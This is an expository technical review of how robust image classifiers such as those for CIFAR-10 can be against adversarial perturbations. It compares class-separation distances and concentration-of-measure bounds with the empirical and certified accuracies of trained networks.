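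A larger pruning radius can remove a whole class. At r = 0.5, only 6,000 of the 12,000 T-shirts and shirts remained, all with the same label, and test accuracy fell to 49.5%. The classifier trained on them predicts that label for every input, which is also the solution the conflict graph gives when every example of one class conflicts with every example of the other.

On the original CIFAR-10 images, pruning at the usual L∞ radius of 0.031 would remove no images. Dai and colleagues tried a similar idea for neural networks at an L2 radius of 3, where conflicts exist. They removed the CIFAR-10 images that even the best possible classifier could not always get right and trained a network on the rest. Its loss over the whole training set, including the removed images, was 0.64, compared with 0.57 for a network trained on all the images.

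## Comparing the limit with what trained classifiers achieve

For CIFAR-10's training images, the distances between classes allow 100% robust accuracy at every L∞ radius below 27/255 and every L2 radius below about 1.4. Trained networks have much lower robust accuracy on test images, even at radii several times smaller.

### Accuracy under attack

Researchers usually estimate robust accuracy by attacking a network and measuring the share of images it still labels correctly. The RobustBench leaderboard does this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network on it had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 had 44.04%. An ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% had a robust accuracy of zero.

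The best robust accuracy has since risen to about 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust networks from the leaderboard at this radius and ranks a network by Amini and colleagues first, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. A caption in the same paper gives the range of robust accuracy as 27% to 64%, which must be a mistake, since the leaderboard already listed 65.87% in 2020. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first. Brau and colleagues give that network's robust accuracy as 74%, so the choice of leader hardly affects the comparison with the limit.

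At 8/255, the best network fails on about a quarter of the test images. It mislabels 6.4% without any attack and another 18.3% under attack.

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust one. On average, the robust networks are 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The measured distances do not make this loss necessary.

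### Certified accuracy

A valid certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with an attack can overestimate it, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one failed. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports what appear to be the highest certified L2 accuracies on CIFAR-10. Its network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so a single pass through it gives each image's certified radius.

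The table compares their results with the limit, which is 100% in every row. The second column gives half the minimum distance between training images of different classes, divided by the test radius.

| L2 radius | Half the minimum distance, as a multiple of the radius | Certified, CIFAR-10 images only | Certified, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 10.0 | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 | 5.0 | 58.8% | 68.6% |
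| 108/255 | 3.3 | 43.3% | 55.8% |

The last column comes from a network with 512 million weights, twice as many as the one before it. This larger network also learned from images generated by a diffusion model. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, close to an ordinary network's. It therefore labels almost 37% of the test images correctly but cannot certify them at 108/255.

Some of these images may in fact be robust. In late 2020, the best network on RobustBench kept 80.53% accuracy under attack at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best certified accuracy is 55.8%, at a smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). The two figures come from different networks, so we cannot tell how much of the difference is due to weak proofs and how much is due to weak attacks.

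An L2 certificate guarantees little in L∞. If a perturbation changes each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by ε, its L2 size is 55.4ε. A certificate at an L2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers L∞ perturbations only up to about 1.9/255. Covering 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74, which no classifier can reach on every training image because half the smallest L2 distance between training images of different classes is 1.42. This limit does not apply to methods that certify L∞ robustness directly.

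### Training on the test set

Networks might fall short of the limit because they cannot represent a sufficiently robust classifier. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks with access to the test images, which would be unfair in an ordinary evaluation. They used a 40-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a smaller convolutional network for MNIST. They trained all three networks with robust self-training, which minimises a weighted sum of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones.

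On CIFAR-10, the resulting network labelled every test image correctly and kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at an L∞ radius of 0.031. Its accuracy under attack was 99.90% on SVHN at the same radius and 99.98% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1.

When the same architecture was trained with the same method on only the training images, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set was 41.75%. Yang and colleagues' best result without dropout was 48.58%, using TRADES, a method that penalises the network when a perturbation changes its output. This was not the highest figure of its time. RobustBench lists another TRADES network at 53.08% for the same radius under stronger attacks, which is still far below 99.99%.

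The experiment shows that the architecture has enough capacity to fit these 10,000 images and withstand the attack on all but one of them. The network had already learned the right answers for these images, so the result does not show that it could do as well on unseen ones. A nearest-neighbour rule that stores the test images would also label all of them correctly.

Yang and colleagues did not report the distances between test images, but the result is also indirect evidence about them. If the true robust accuracy is 99.99%, only one test image can fail, so any conflicting pair in the test set must include that image.

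This inference assumes that the attack found an adversarial example wherever one existed. For their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent with ten steps of size ε/5. Each step moves the image in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping the total change within ε. The appendix with the 99.99% figure does not specify the attack, but it was probably the same one. This kind of attack can miss an adversarial example because it checks only the inputs along its path.

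Many earlier robustness results have been misleading. The RobustBench rankings of late 2020 include four published defences with robust accuracy below 2% under AutoAttack, one of them at exactly zero. A certificate at 0.031 for each test image would settle whether the result for Yang and colleagues' network is misleading, but they did not compute one.

### Robust on training images, fragile on new ones

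The robust networks that Yang and colleagues trained without the test set still came fairly close to the limit on their training images. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 0.031 under the ten-step attack. Each training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the gap between training and test accuracy that the paper reports.

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
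| Adversarial training | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| Robust self-training | 85.29% | 41.75% |
| TRADES | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 78.81% | 52.32% |

Most of the shortfall on test images is a failure to generalise. The adversarially trained network resists the attack on more than nine in ten training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Its clean accuracy also falls, from 99.84% on training images to 83.51% on test images, a drop only a third as large as the drop in robust accuracy.

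Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the gap between training and test robustness with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. For TRADES, the gap shrank from 42.65 to 26.49 points, but about three-quarters of this reduction came from lower robustness on the training images rather than higher robustness on the test images.

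SVHN shows the same problem more clearly. With dropout, the gap between training and test robustness for TRADES fell from 23.88 to 5.97 points, and test robustness rose from 58.12% to 63.24%. But training robustness fell from 82% to 69%, even though training images of different classes are far enough apart to allow 100% at this radius, apart from the three images removed earlier. A network can therefore generalise well and still be far from the limit, because it has not fitted its training set.

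Additional training images help more consistently. When Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data of a 256-million-weight network, its certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255, from 58.8% to 68.0% at 72/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. The gain grew with the radius. Since the network was otherwise the same, lack of data must account for a good part of the original shortfall.

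Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images and less robust on new ones.

More data brings diminishing returns, though. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, measured how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the number of training images. Brau and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about 5 percentage points for each doubling of the training set. At that rate, raising accuracy from 60% to 95% would take seven doublings, from 50,000 images to 6.4 million. This assumes that the trend continues, which no one has tested up to 95%.

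Very large-scale adversarial training has already used more images than that. According to Brau and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million distinct generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74%. Their fitted trend levels off at about 90%, and approaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. The trend describes one family of training methods, so 90% is not a limit on all classifiers. Generated images also differ from new photographs, because the generator learned from a limited set of images.

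### Why robustness can take more examples

A simple model shows how robustness can require more data than accuracy even when a robust classifier exists. It is based on a linear example in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Suppose each input has 10,000 values. In class A, each value has a mean of +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that the learner does not know. In class B, every mean has the opposite sign. Each value has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5, so a single value is weak evidence of the class.

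The learner reverses the signs of its class B examples and averages all the examples to estimate the pattern. It then multiplies each value of a new input by the corresponding value of this estimate, adds up the products and predicts A if the sum is positive. With a single training example, the estimate is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the 10,000 products are added, so the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

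An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5 shifts each one in the direction that hurts the classifier, which lowers its margin by half the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum. Robust accuracy is below 0.1% after training on one example, about 30% after four, and above 99.9% after 25. A classifier built from the true pattern would be almost perfectly robust without any training.

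The distances between examples do not reveal this difficulty. Two examples from different classes will almost certainly differ by more than 20 in at least one of their 10,000 values, so half the L∞ distance between them is more than 20 times ε. A nearest-neighbour rule would therefore be robust on every stored example, even though the data contain too little information for the averaging rule to be robust on new ones.

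In this model, one example is enough for high accuracy in any number of dimensions d, provided the noise grows no faster than d^(1/4). At a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness can then grow in proportion to √d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

Gaussian classes overlap slightly, since any input could come from either. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied distributions without this overlap, for which some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. With n training examples, the classifier with the widest margin has an expected clean error of at most a constant divided by n. But for a large family of these distributions, every learning method that produces a linear classifier has an expected robust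 error of at least a constant times d/n, where d is the input dimension. If the two constants were equal, reducing the robust error to the bound on clean error would take at least 3,072 times as many examples in 3,072 dimensions.

They also found that when ε is much smaller than the gap between the classes, one of their methods achieves a robust error proportional to 1/n, without the factor d. CIFAR-10's minimum L∞ distance is almost seven times the usual ε, but the theorem does not establish whether this is enough. Neither result applies directly to neural networks, which are not linear.

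Network size can also limit robustness. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied ReLU networks that classify two well-separated classes. A network of moderate size can be robust on its training set. For some distributions, however, low robust error on new inputs requires a size exponential in d, even if a linear boundary separates the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, a size exponential in k is enough, but in the worst case the required size still grows exponentially with k.

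This result is compatible with the 99.99% that Yang and colleagues achieved. Their network had to be robust around 10,000 known test images, while the theorem concerns every input the distribution can produce. Fitting 10,000 more images takes far less capacity than covering a whole high-dimensional distribution. The theorem does not show that natural images are among the hard distributions, and the steady gains from generated images suggest that natural images are easier than the worst case.

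### The nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which it stores, the nearest-neighbour rule is correct and robust at every L∞ radius below 27/255. No trained network is known to match this result. But the rule classifies new images poorly even without an attack. The notes for Stanford's course CS231n give its test accuracy on raw pixels as 38.6% with L1 distance and 35.4% with L2, compared with 10% for guessing.

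More than 60% of test images are therefore closer to a training image of another class than to any training image of their own class. One reason is that other classes supply 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, so there are nine times as many chances of a close match. Pixel distance also depends heavily on brightness, background and position. A brown horse on grass can be closer to a brown deer on grass than to a white horse on snow.

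Yang and colleagues' random-label experiment supports this explanation. After random labeling, about nine-tenths of the images that shared a class with a given image have a different label from it. If these had usually been much nearer to it than the other images were, the mean distance to the nearest out-of-class example would have dropped sharply, but in L∞ it barely changed.

Such errors can occur even when the classes are separated. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of another class, but its nearest training image of the right class may be farther away still. The margin bound guarantees that the rule is robust at 0.031 only if the nearest right-class training image is at least 0.062 closer than any training image of another class. A test image at the minimum distance of 0.220 therefore needs a right-class training image within about 0.158.

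Typical distances to the nearest image are about three times that. A larger training set would reduce them, but slowly. If images varied along 20 independent directions, cutting the distances to a third would take roughly 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, times as many images. The number of directions is uncertain. Also, for many images the nearest out-of-class neighbour is farther away than 0.220, so the distance to their own class could be larger.

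The nearest-neighbour rule works well on MNIST because the digits are centred on a plain background, so pixel distance reflects a digit's shape much more than it reflects an animal's shape in a photograph. For CIFAR-10, a network must learn which differences between pixels matter. The best robust network correctly classifies about 75% of test images under attack, roughly twice the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy on unmodified images.

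### What a Lipschitz certificate can express

For certified networks, the first obstacle was fitting the training data rather than generalising from it. Huster and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. They computed its certificates from the product of its layer norms, which they penalised during training. A stronger penalty at first enlarged the certified radii, but it also reduced clean accuracy, and eventually the radii stopped growing. The same happened on the training images, and adding layers helped little.

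Huster and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way they bounded the Lipschitz constant. The absolute-value function |x| has a slope of −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. A network can compute it with two ReLU units as

|x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

In L∞, the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit. Each unit in the first layer has a single incoming weight of 1 or −1, so that layer's norm is 1. The output layer adds the two units with weights of 1, so its norm is 2. The product of the norms is 2, twice the true constant, so using it in place of the true constant halves every certified radius.

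No other arrangement of ReLU layers avoids this, because for |x| the lower limit on the product described earlier is also 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns still has a true constant of 1, but its product is at least 10, so the certified radii are at most a tenth of those the true constant would give.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit from L∞ to L2 by claiming that a matrix's L2 norm never exceeds its L∞ norm. This is false for a column with two entries of 1, which has an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √2. The layer norms of the two-unit network for |x| still multiply to 2 in L2, because each is √2, but the general L2 limit needs a different proof.

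One early remedy was to bound two layers together by taking the largest slope that any combination of hidden units being on or off could produce. For |x|, this gives the correct constant of 1, because the slopes cancel when both units are on. Huster and colleagues found that this method certified more MNIST images than multiplying the norms. The bound can still be too large, because it includes combinations that no input can produce.

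Later networks changed the units. The sorting units mentioned earlier reorder a group of values without changing them. To compute |x|, a network can pass x and −x to a sorting unit, which returns |x| first and −|x| second, and then output the first. Both layers have an L∞ norm of 1, so the product of their norms equals the true Lipschitz constant of |x|. Hu and colleagues use a simpler unit that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs and leaves the others unchanged, and they show that it can also be used to sort pairs.

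ReLU units can do the same if the layer also passes its input forward. Brau and colleagues describe residual layers designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With one ReLU unit, such a layer can compute x + 2·max(−x, 0), which equals |x|. They cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded region. So Huster and colleagues' limit comes from multiplying the norms of plain layers, and networks with other designs can avoid it while still using ReLU units.

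These approximation results apply to functions with a single output. A ten-class classifier outputs ten scores, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent theorem for several outputs. The original theorem for sorting units also uses L∞, so it does not immediately apply to the L2 certificates that most of these networks provide.

Changes to the loss addressed a different weakness. A network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still give every class almost the same score, which makes its certificates valid but tiny. To certify an L2 radius of 36/255, the top score must lead the next highest by √2 × 0.141, or 0.20. The loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues requires the same lead over every wrong class. A later loss called EMMA, which Hu and colleagues use, adjusts the required lead to the strongest competing class for each image. Another loss reduces the reward for images whose lead is already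 larger than necessary, so training concentrates on the rest.

A loss can also favour one radius over another, which a comparison at a single radius would hide. An earlier network called AOL certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 test images at 108/255 without generated data, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-weight LipNeXt network. But AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, against 85.0% for LipNeXt, and it certifies fewer images at both smaller radii.

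Better units and losses have not closed the gap to the limit, and some successful architectures still cannot be certified. Standard attention layers, which transformers use to combine parts of their input, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Certificates also depend on correct arithmetic. A common method of estimating a layer's L2 norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable errors in one published certification program. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST's test images at a radius of 1.58, but an attack found more adversarial examples within that radius than a valid certificate would allow. Comparing the certified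 percentage with the limit set by distances between classes would not have exposed the error, because the minimum loss that Dai and colleagues computed for MNIST is still close to zero at an L2 radius of 2.

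## Judging whether the sample speaks for the whole distribution

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs, but a useful classifier must also label new ones. The distances between images in the dataset limit robustness only on those images. The limit for new images depends on how often the distribution, the source of both the dataset and new images, produces nearly identical images of different classes.

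### How distances shrink as the sample grows

More data can only bring the nearest out-of-class example closer, so a sample overstates the limit. To estimate roughly how the distance shrinks with more data, suppose that the images near x vary in m independent directions. This number, the intrinsic dimension, is usually far smaller than the number of pixel values, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. In a sample of n images, the expected number of out-of-class images within a small distance s of x is proportional to n·s^m. The nearest one lies roughly where this expected number reaches 1, so its typical distance from x shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m).

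The minimum over the whole dataset shrinks faster, in proportion to n^(−2/m), because the number of pairs grows as n². The table shows the effect of collecting 100 times as many images.

| Intrinsic dimension m | Fall in a typical distance | Fall in the minimum | Growth in data that halves a typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 60% | 1,024-fold |
| 25 | 17% | 31% | 34 million-fold |
| 40 | 11% | 21% | 1.1 trillion-fold |

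CIFAR-10's minimum L∞ distance of 0.212 would fall to 0.147 if m were 25 and to 0.084 if m were 10. Half of either figure still exceeds the usual radius of 8/255 (0.031). By this estimate, a much larger CIFAR-10 would still have no conflicting pairs at that radius, except any caused by wrong labels.

The estimate assumes that the images are drawn independently, but CIFAR-10 contains near-copies. It also assumes that out-of-class images surround x with a roughly constant density. That is plausible only at short range, and most CIFAR-10 distances are above 0.39, out of a maximum of 1. If a gap separates the classes, the distances stop shrinking as the sample grows once they reach the width of the gap.

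Published minimum distances give a rough check on m. CIFAR-10's minimum is 0.212 in the full training set and 0.27 in Risse and colleagues' sample, which has about a twenty-fifth as many pairs. These two minimums imply an m of about 13. Comparing the train-train minimum with the test-train minimum of 0.220 implies an m of about 25. Each minimum depends on a single pair of images, and chance could easily move it by 5% or 10%, so these estimates only suggest that m is in the tens.

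### A subsampling test

Measuring many distances gives a better estimate. You can set aside 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images as queries and draw random subsets of the other 48,000, doubling in size from 750 to the full 48,000. For each subset, you record the median and 5th percentile of the queries' distances to their nearest out-of-class images. After repeating this with several random draws, you plot the logarithm of the distance against the logarithm of the subset size. The whole test requires less than a tenth of the comparisons in a full search of the training set.

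If the scaling rule holds, the points form a straight line with a slope of −1/m. With m = 25, each doubling of the subset lowers the distance by 2.7%, and the whole 64-fold range lowers it by 15%. A straight line means that more data would keep lowering the distance, at least for a while. If the line flattens towards the right, that suggests the distances are approaching a gap between the classes.

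The test cannot detect close pairs that are too rare to appear in the sample. For example, a distribution could consist of a trillion pairs of images, each pair a cat and a dog 0.01 apart in L∞ and far from all other images. A random sample of 50,000 images would have a 0.06% chance of containing both images from even one pair, so it would almost certainly look well separated at every subset size. Yet at ε = 0.005, no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy on new images.

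Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes might come close together in an infinite sample. They argue that such close images must be rare, since none appear in the test sets, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets is therefore still possible. The test sets support a limited version of this claim. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a training image of another class within 0.063, twice the usual radius. If new images come from the same source, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of them would be that close to a training image of another class. But this bound covers only closeness to the 50,000 stored training images. New images from the twin distribution would pass the same check, because their twins are missing from the training set.

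Certified accuracy on unseen images is stronger evidence about the distribution. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10's test images at an L2 radius of 36/255. Apart from sampling error and the few test images with near-copies in the training set, this shows that a classifier can be correct and robust on about that share of new images. If the distribution consisted of pairs of equally likely images from different classes, with each pair closer together than twice this radius, no classifier could be correct and robust on more than 50% of images.

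### Random labels pass the separation test

The classes in a sample can be clearly separated even when the labels are meaningless. The table gives the L∞ distances from Yang and colleagues' random-label experiment for all four datasets.

| Dataset | ε | Minimum train-train, true labels | Random labels | Mean train-train, true labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
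| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

With random labels, the closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10's training set is 0.125 apart. Half of that is about 16/255, twice the usual radius of 8/255, so the nearest-neighbour rule is correct and robust at that radius on every randomly labelled training image. The test-train minimum is 0.098, and half of that also exceeds the radius. But any classifier's expected accuracy on new images is 10%, because their labels are random. Passing the separation test at 8/255 is therefore little evidence that the task can be learned.

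MNIST also passes with random labels at its usual radius of 0.1. SVHN fails because at least one pair of its images differs by at most three steps in any pixel value, and Restricted ImageNet fails because it contains duplicates. With ten classes, random labelling gives any two images different labels 90% of the time, so the result depends mainly on whether the dataset contains near-copies.

Yang and colleagues conclude from this experiment that images of different classes are farther apart than images of the same class. For CIFAR-10, the minimum distance supports this much better than the mean, which barely changes with true labels. On MNIST, true labels raise the mean by 0.088, which fits the nearest-neighbour rule's much higher accuracy on digits. This change in the mean is therefore a better guide than the separation itself to how well pixel distance reflects the classes.

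### Limits from concentration of measure

Several theorems derive limits from the whole distribution instead of a sample. They start from a classifier's error region, the set of inputs it mislabels. An attacker succeeds on every input within ε of this region. In some high-dimensional distributions, any region with noticeable probability lies close to almost all inputs, a property called concentration of measure. A classifier with even a small error rate is then vulnerable on almost all inputs.

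Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, trace this argument to Gilmer and colleagues, who proved it in 2018 for inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere. Fawzi and colleagues extended it to images generated from Gaussian noise. If the generator has a small Lipschitz constant, a small change in the noise changes the image only slightly, so the concentration of the noise carries over to the images. Shafahi and colleagues treated more general distributions on the sphere and the cube.

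Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody then gave a version for any distribution and any distance. It uses the concentration function

h(α, ε) = the smallest possible probability of lying within ε of a region that has probability at least α.

If a classifier mislabels a share α of inputs, an attacker with radius ε can cause errors on at least a share h(α, ε) of all inputs.

For a Gaussian distribution whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, the L2 value is

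h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(α) is −2.33. A perturbation of size 2.33 therefore raises the error to at least 50%, and one of size 4.65 raises it to at least 99%. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 55, so the second perturbation is only 8% of the input's length.

In these theorems, an error is an answer that differs from the true class of the perturbed input, whereas robust accuracy compares the answer with the label of the original image. The two definitions agree if no permitted perturbation changes the true class. Under the theorems' definition, a classifier that is right everywhere has no error region, so it is perfectly robust however close the classes are. Concentration therefore limits only imperfect classifiers and doesn't rule out a robust classifier on separated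 data.

### Measuring concentration on images

The theorems matter for photographs only if photographs are concentrated in this sense. In an early measurement on MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from all the images. That is more than three times the half-distance of 2.03 that 95% of MNIST images reach. But an average is weak evidence about the images closest to the region, which an attacker would reach first.

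Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for regions that contain a share α of the images and have few other images within ε. Searching all regions is infeasible, so for L∞ they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They proved that such a search can converge to the true concentration function as the numbers of boxes and images grow. Their practical algorithm chooses the boxes by clustering, which is not guaranteed to find the best ones.

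In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used a simpler region, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The distance from an image to this boundary has an exact formula, the same one that gives a linear classifier's robust radius. They took candidate directions from a principal component analysis and placed each boundary so that one side contained a share α of the images. They kept the region with the fewest images within ε of it.

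Both methods choose the region on one half of the images and measure it on the other. The table gives the share of held-out images in the region and the share in or within ε of it.

| Dataset | L∞ radius | Boxes: region | Region plus ε | Flat boundary: region | Region plus ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 6.13% | 17.46% | 5.24% | 8.01% |
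| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% | 10.17% | 5.23% | 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% | 5.14% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% | 5.19% | 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an error region containing about 5% of the images can therefore grow by as little as one percentage point under attack. The best possible region would grow no more than this, so concentration alone does not prevent a classifier with 5% error from reaching about 93.7% robust accuracy. The earlier estimate from boxes was lower, at about 82%, because of the search method rather than the images.

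A test on artificial data supports using flat boundaries rather than boxes. For Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, with α = 5% and an L∞ radius of 1, the true value of h is 25.95%. Prescott and colleagues' method, which uses flat boundaries, gave 26.37%, while the method that uses boxes gave 89.75%.

Trained networks lose far more accuracy than this. Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their box regions with the network of Madry and colleagues, whose error on CIFAR-10 rises from 12.70% to 52.96% under attack at 8/255. A box region with a slightly higher initial error of 14.22% grew only to 29.21%. On MNIST at 0.3, the network's error rose from 1.20% to 10.70% and the region's from 1.35% to 8.28%, so the network looked nearly optimal. A region with a flat boundary, tested later, grew only from 1.25% to 1.75%, so the network no longer looks nearly optimal.

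A sample gives a more reliable estimate of the share of images on one side of a flat boundary than of the smallest distance between classes. The share is a proportion, which a few thousand held-out images can estimate well. Prescott and colleagues prove that the number of images needed for a given precision grows only slightly faster than the dimension. The smallest distance is harder to estimate because one unseen pair can change it completely.

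However, it may not be possible to train the classifier that corresponds to a small h, because it would have to err only on images beyond some flat boundary. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, prove that for two Gaussian clusters, the region that grows least in L2 is a half-space facing away from the other cluster. For small α, this region is far from the class boundary, and any sensible classifier would be right there. Real classifiers err mostly near the class boundary.

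They also point out that h does not depend on the labels. Relabelling CIFAR-10 at random would leave every figure in the table unchanged, so the concentration test has the same weakness as the separation test.

To account for labels, Zhang and Evans use CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They calculate an image's label uncertainty by subtracting the share of people who chose the assigned label from 1, then adding the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 90% say "cat" and 10% say "dog" for an image labelled as a cat, the score is 0.2. A score near 2 means almost everyone chose the same alternative. Images that current networks mislabel have much higher scores than randomly selected images.

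They then search only for error regions whose average uncertainty is about as high as that of current networks' errors. This lowers the estimated limit considerably for CIFAR-10, at both 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. This limit applies to classifiers that make the same kind of errors as today's networks, so a method that made different errors could exceed it. The search is also heuristic, so part of the drop could come from missing the best region under the extra condition.

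### Data confined to small regions

The theorems of Gilmer, Shafahi and their colleagues apply to distributions that spread their probability widely. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that these limits need not apply to data confined to small regions. They call such data concentrated, meaning that most of the probability fits into a tiny volume. Xiong and colleagues use "high concentration" for a different property, one that makes robustness impossible because every region of noticeable probability is close to almost all of the distribution.

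Pal and colleagues first prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume. Their result applies to inputs scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If some classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs under L2 perturbations of size ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most C·e^(−dε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

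The proof relies on how quickly volumes shrink in high dimensions. The classifier is robust only at inputs that lie at least ε inside their class's region, and almost all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.9 has only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume of a ball of radius 1. Scaling CIFAR-10 so that the longest possible image has length 1 turns an L2 radius of 0.5 into 0.009, which makes e^(−dε) about 10⁻¹². So if any classifier has high robust accuracy at this radius, the images of at least one class occupy a tiny part of the space.

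A small volume is necessary but not sufficient, since all the classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues give a sufficient condition: each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and an input of class k lies within 2ε of another class's set with probability at most γ. Some classifier then fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs. When δ and γ are both zero, this is the condition that classes be more than 2ε apart, applied to the distribution instead of a sample.

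Their main example shows how such data escape the bound of Shafahi and colleagues. On a sphere in d dimensions, that bound gives the probability that an input of the smaller class has an adversarial example within ε as at least

1 − A·B·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

where A is the highest density of the class and B is a constant that depends on d. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If A·B is 1,000, at least 99.98% of the class is vulnerable. If A·B is 10 million, the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

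In the example, class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P on the sphere, and class 2 is uniform over the rest. Class 1 inputs are equally likely to be at any distance from P between 0 and 0.1, so their density rises steeply towards P. The highest density A is infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

A flat boundary at a distance of 0.1 from P separates the two classes. At ε = 0.01, an attacker can push only the outermost tenth of class 1 across it. In high dimensions almost all of class 2 is far from P, so if the classes are equally common, robust accuracy is about 95%. The classes touch at the boundary, so the minimum distance between them would approach zero as the sample grows. A classifier can therefore be robust on most of a distribution even when there is no gap between the classes.

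Pal and colleagues infer that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images are probably confined in this way, because people and certified networks classify many of them robustly. The inference is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show how to find the small sets. Pal and colleagues note that their results are compatible with the earlier theorems, which assume widely spread data, and with proofs that finding a robust classifier can be computationally hard.

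### A bound from the Bayes error

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for CIFAR-10. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have without an attacker, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. The paper's example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

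Their method blurs each class's probability density by averaging it over the permitted perturbations, which makes the classes overlap more. They prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents in the plane, blurring with an L∞ radius of 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%.

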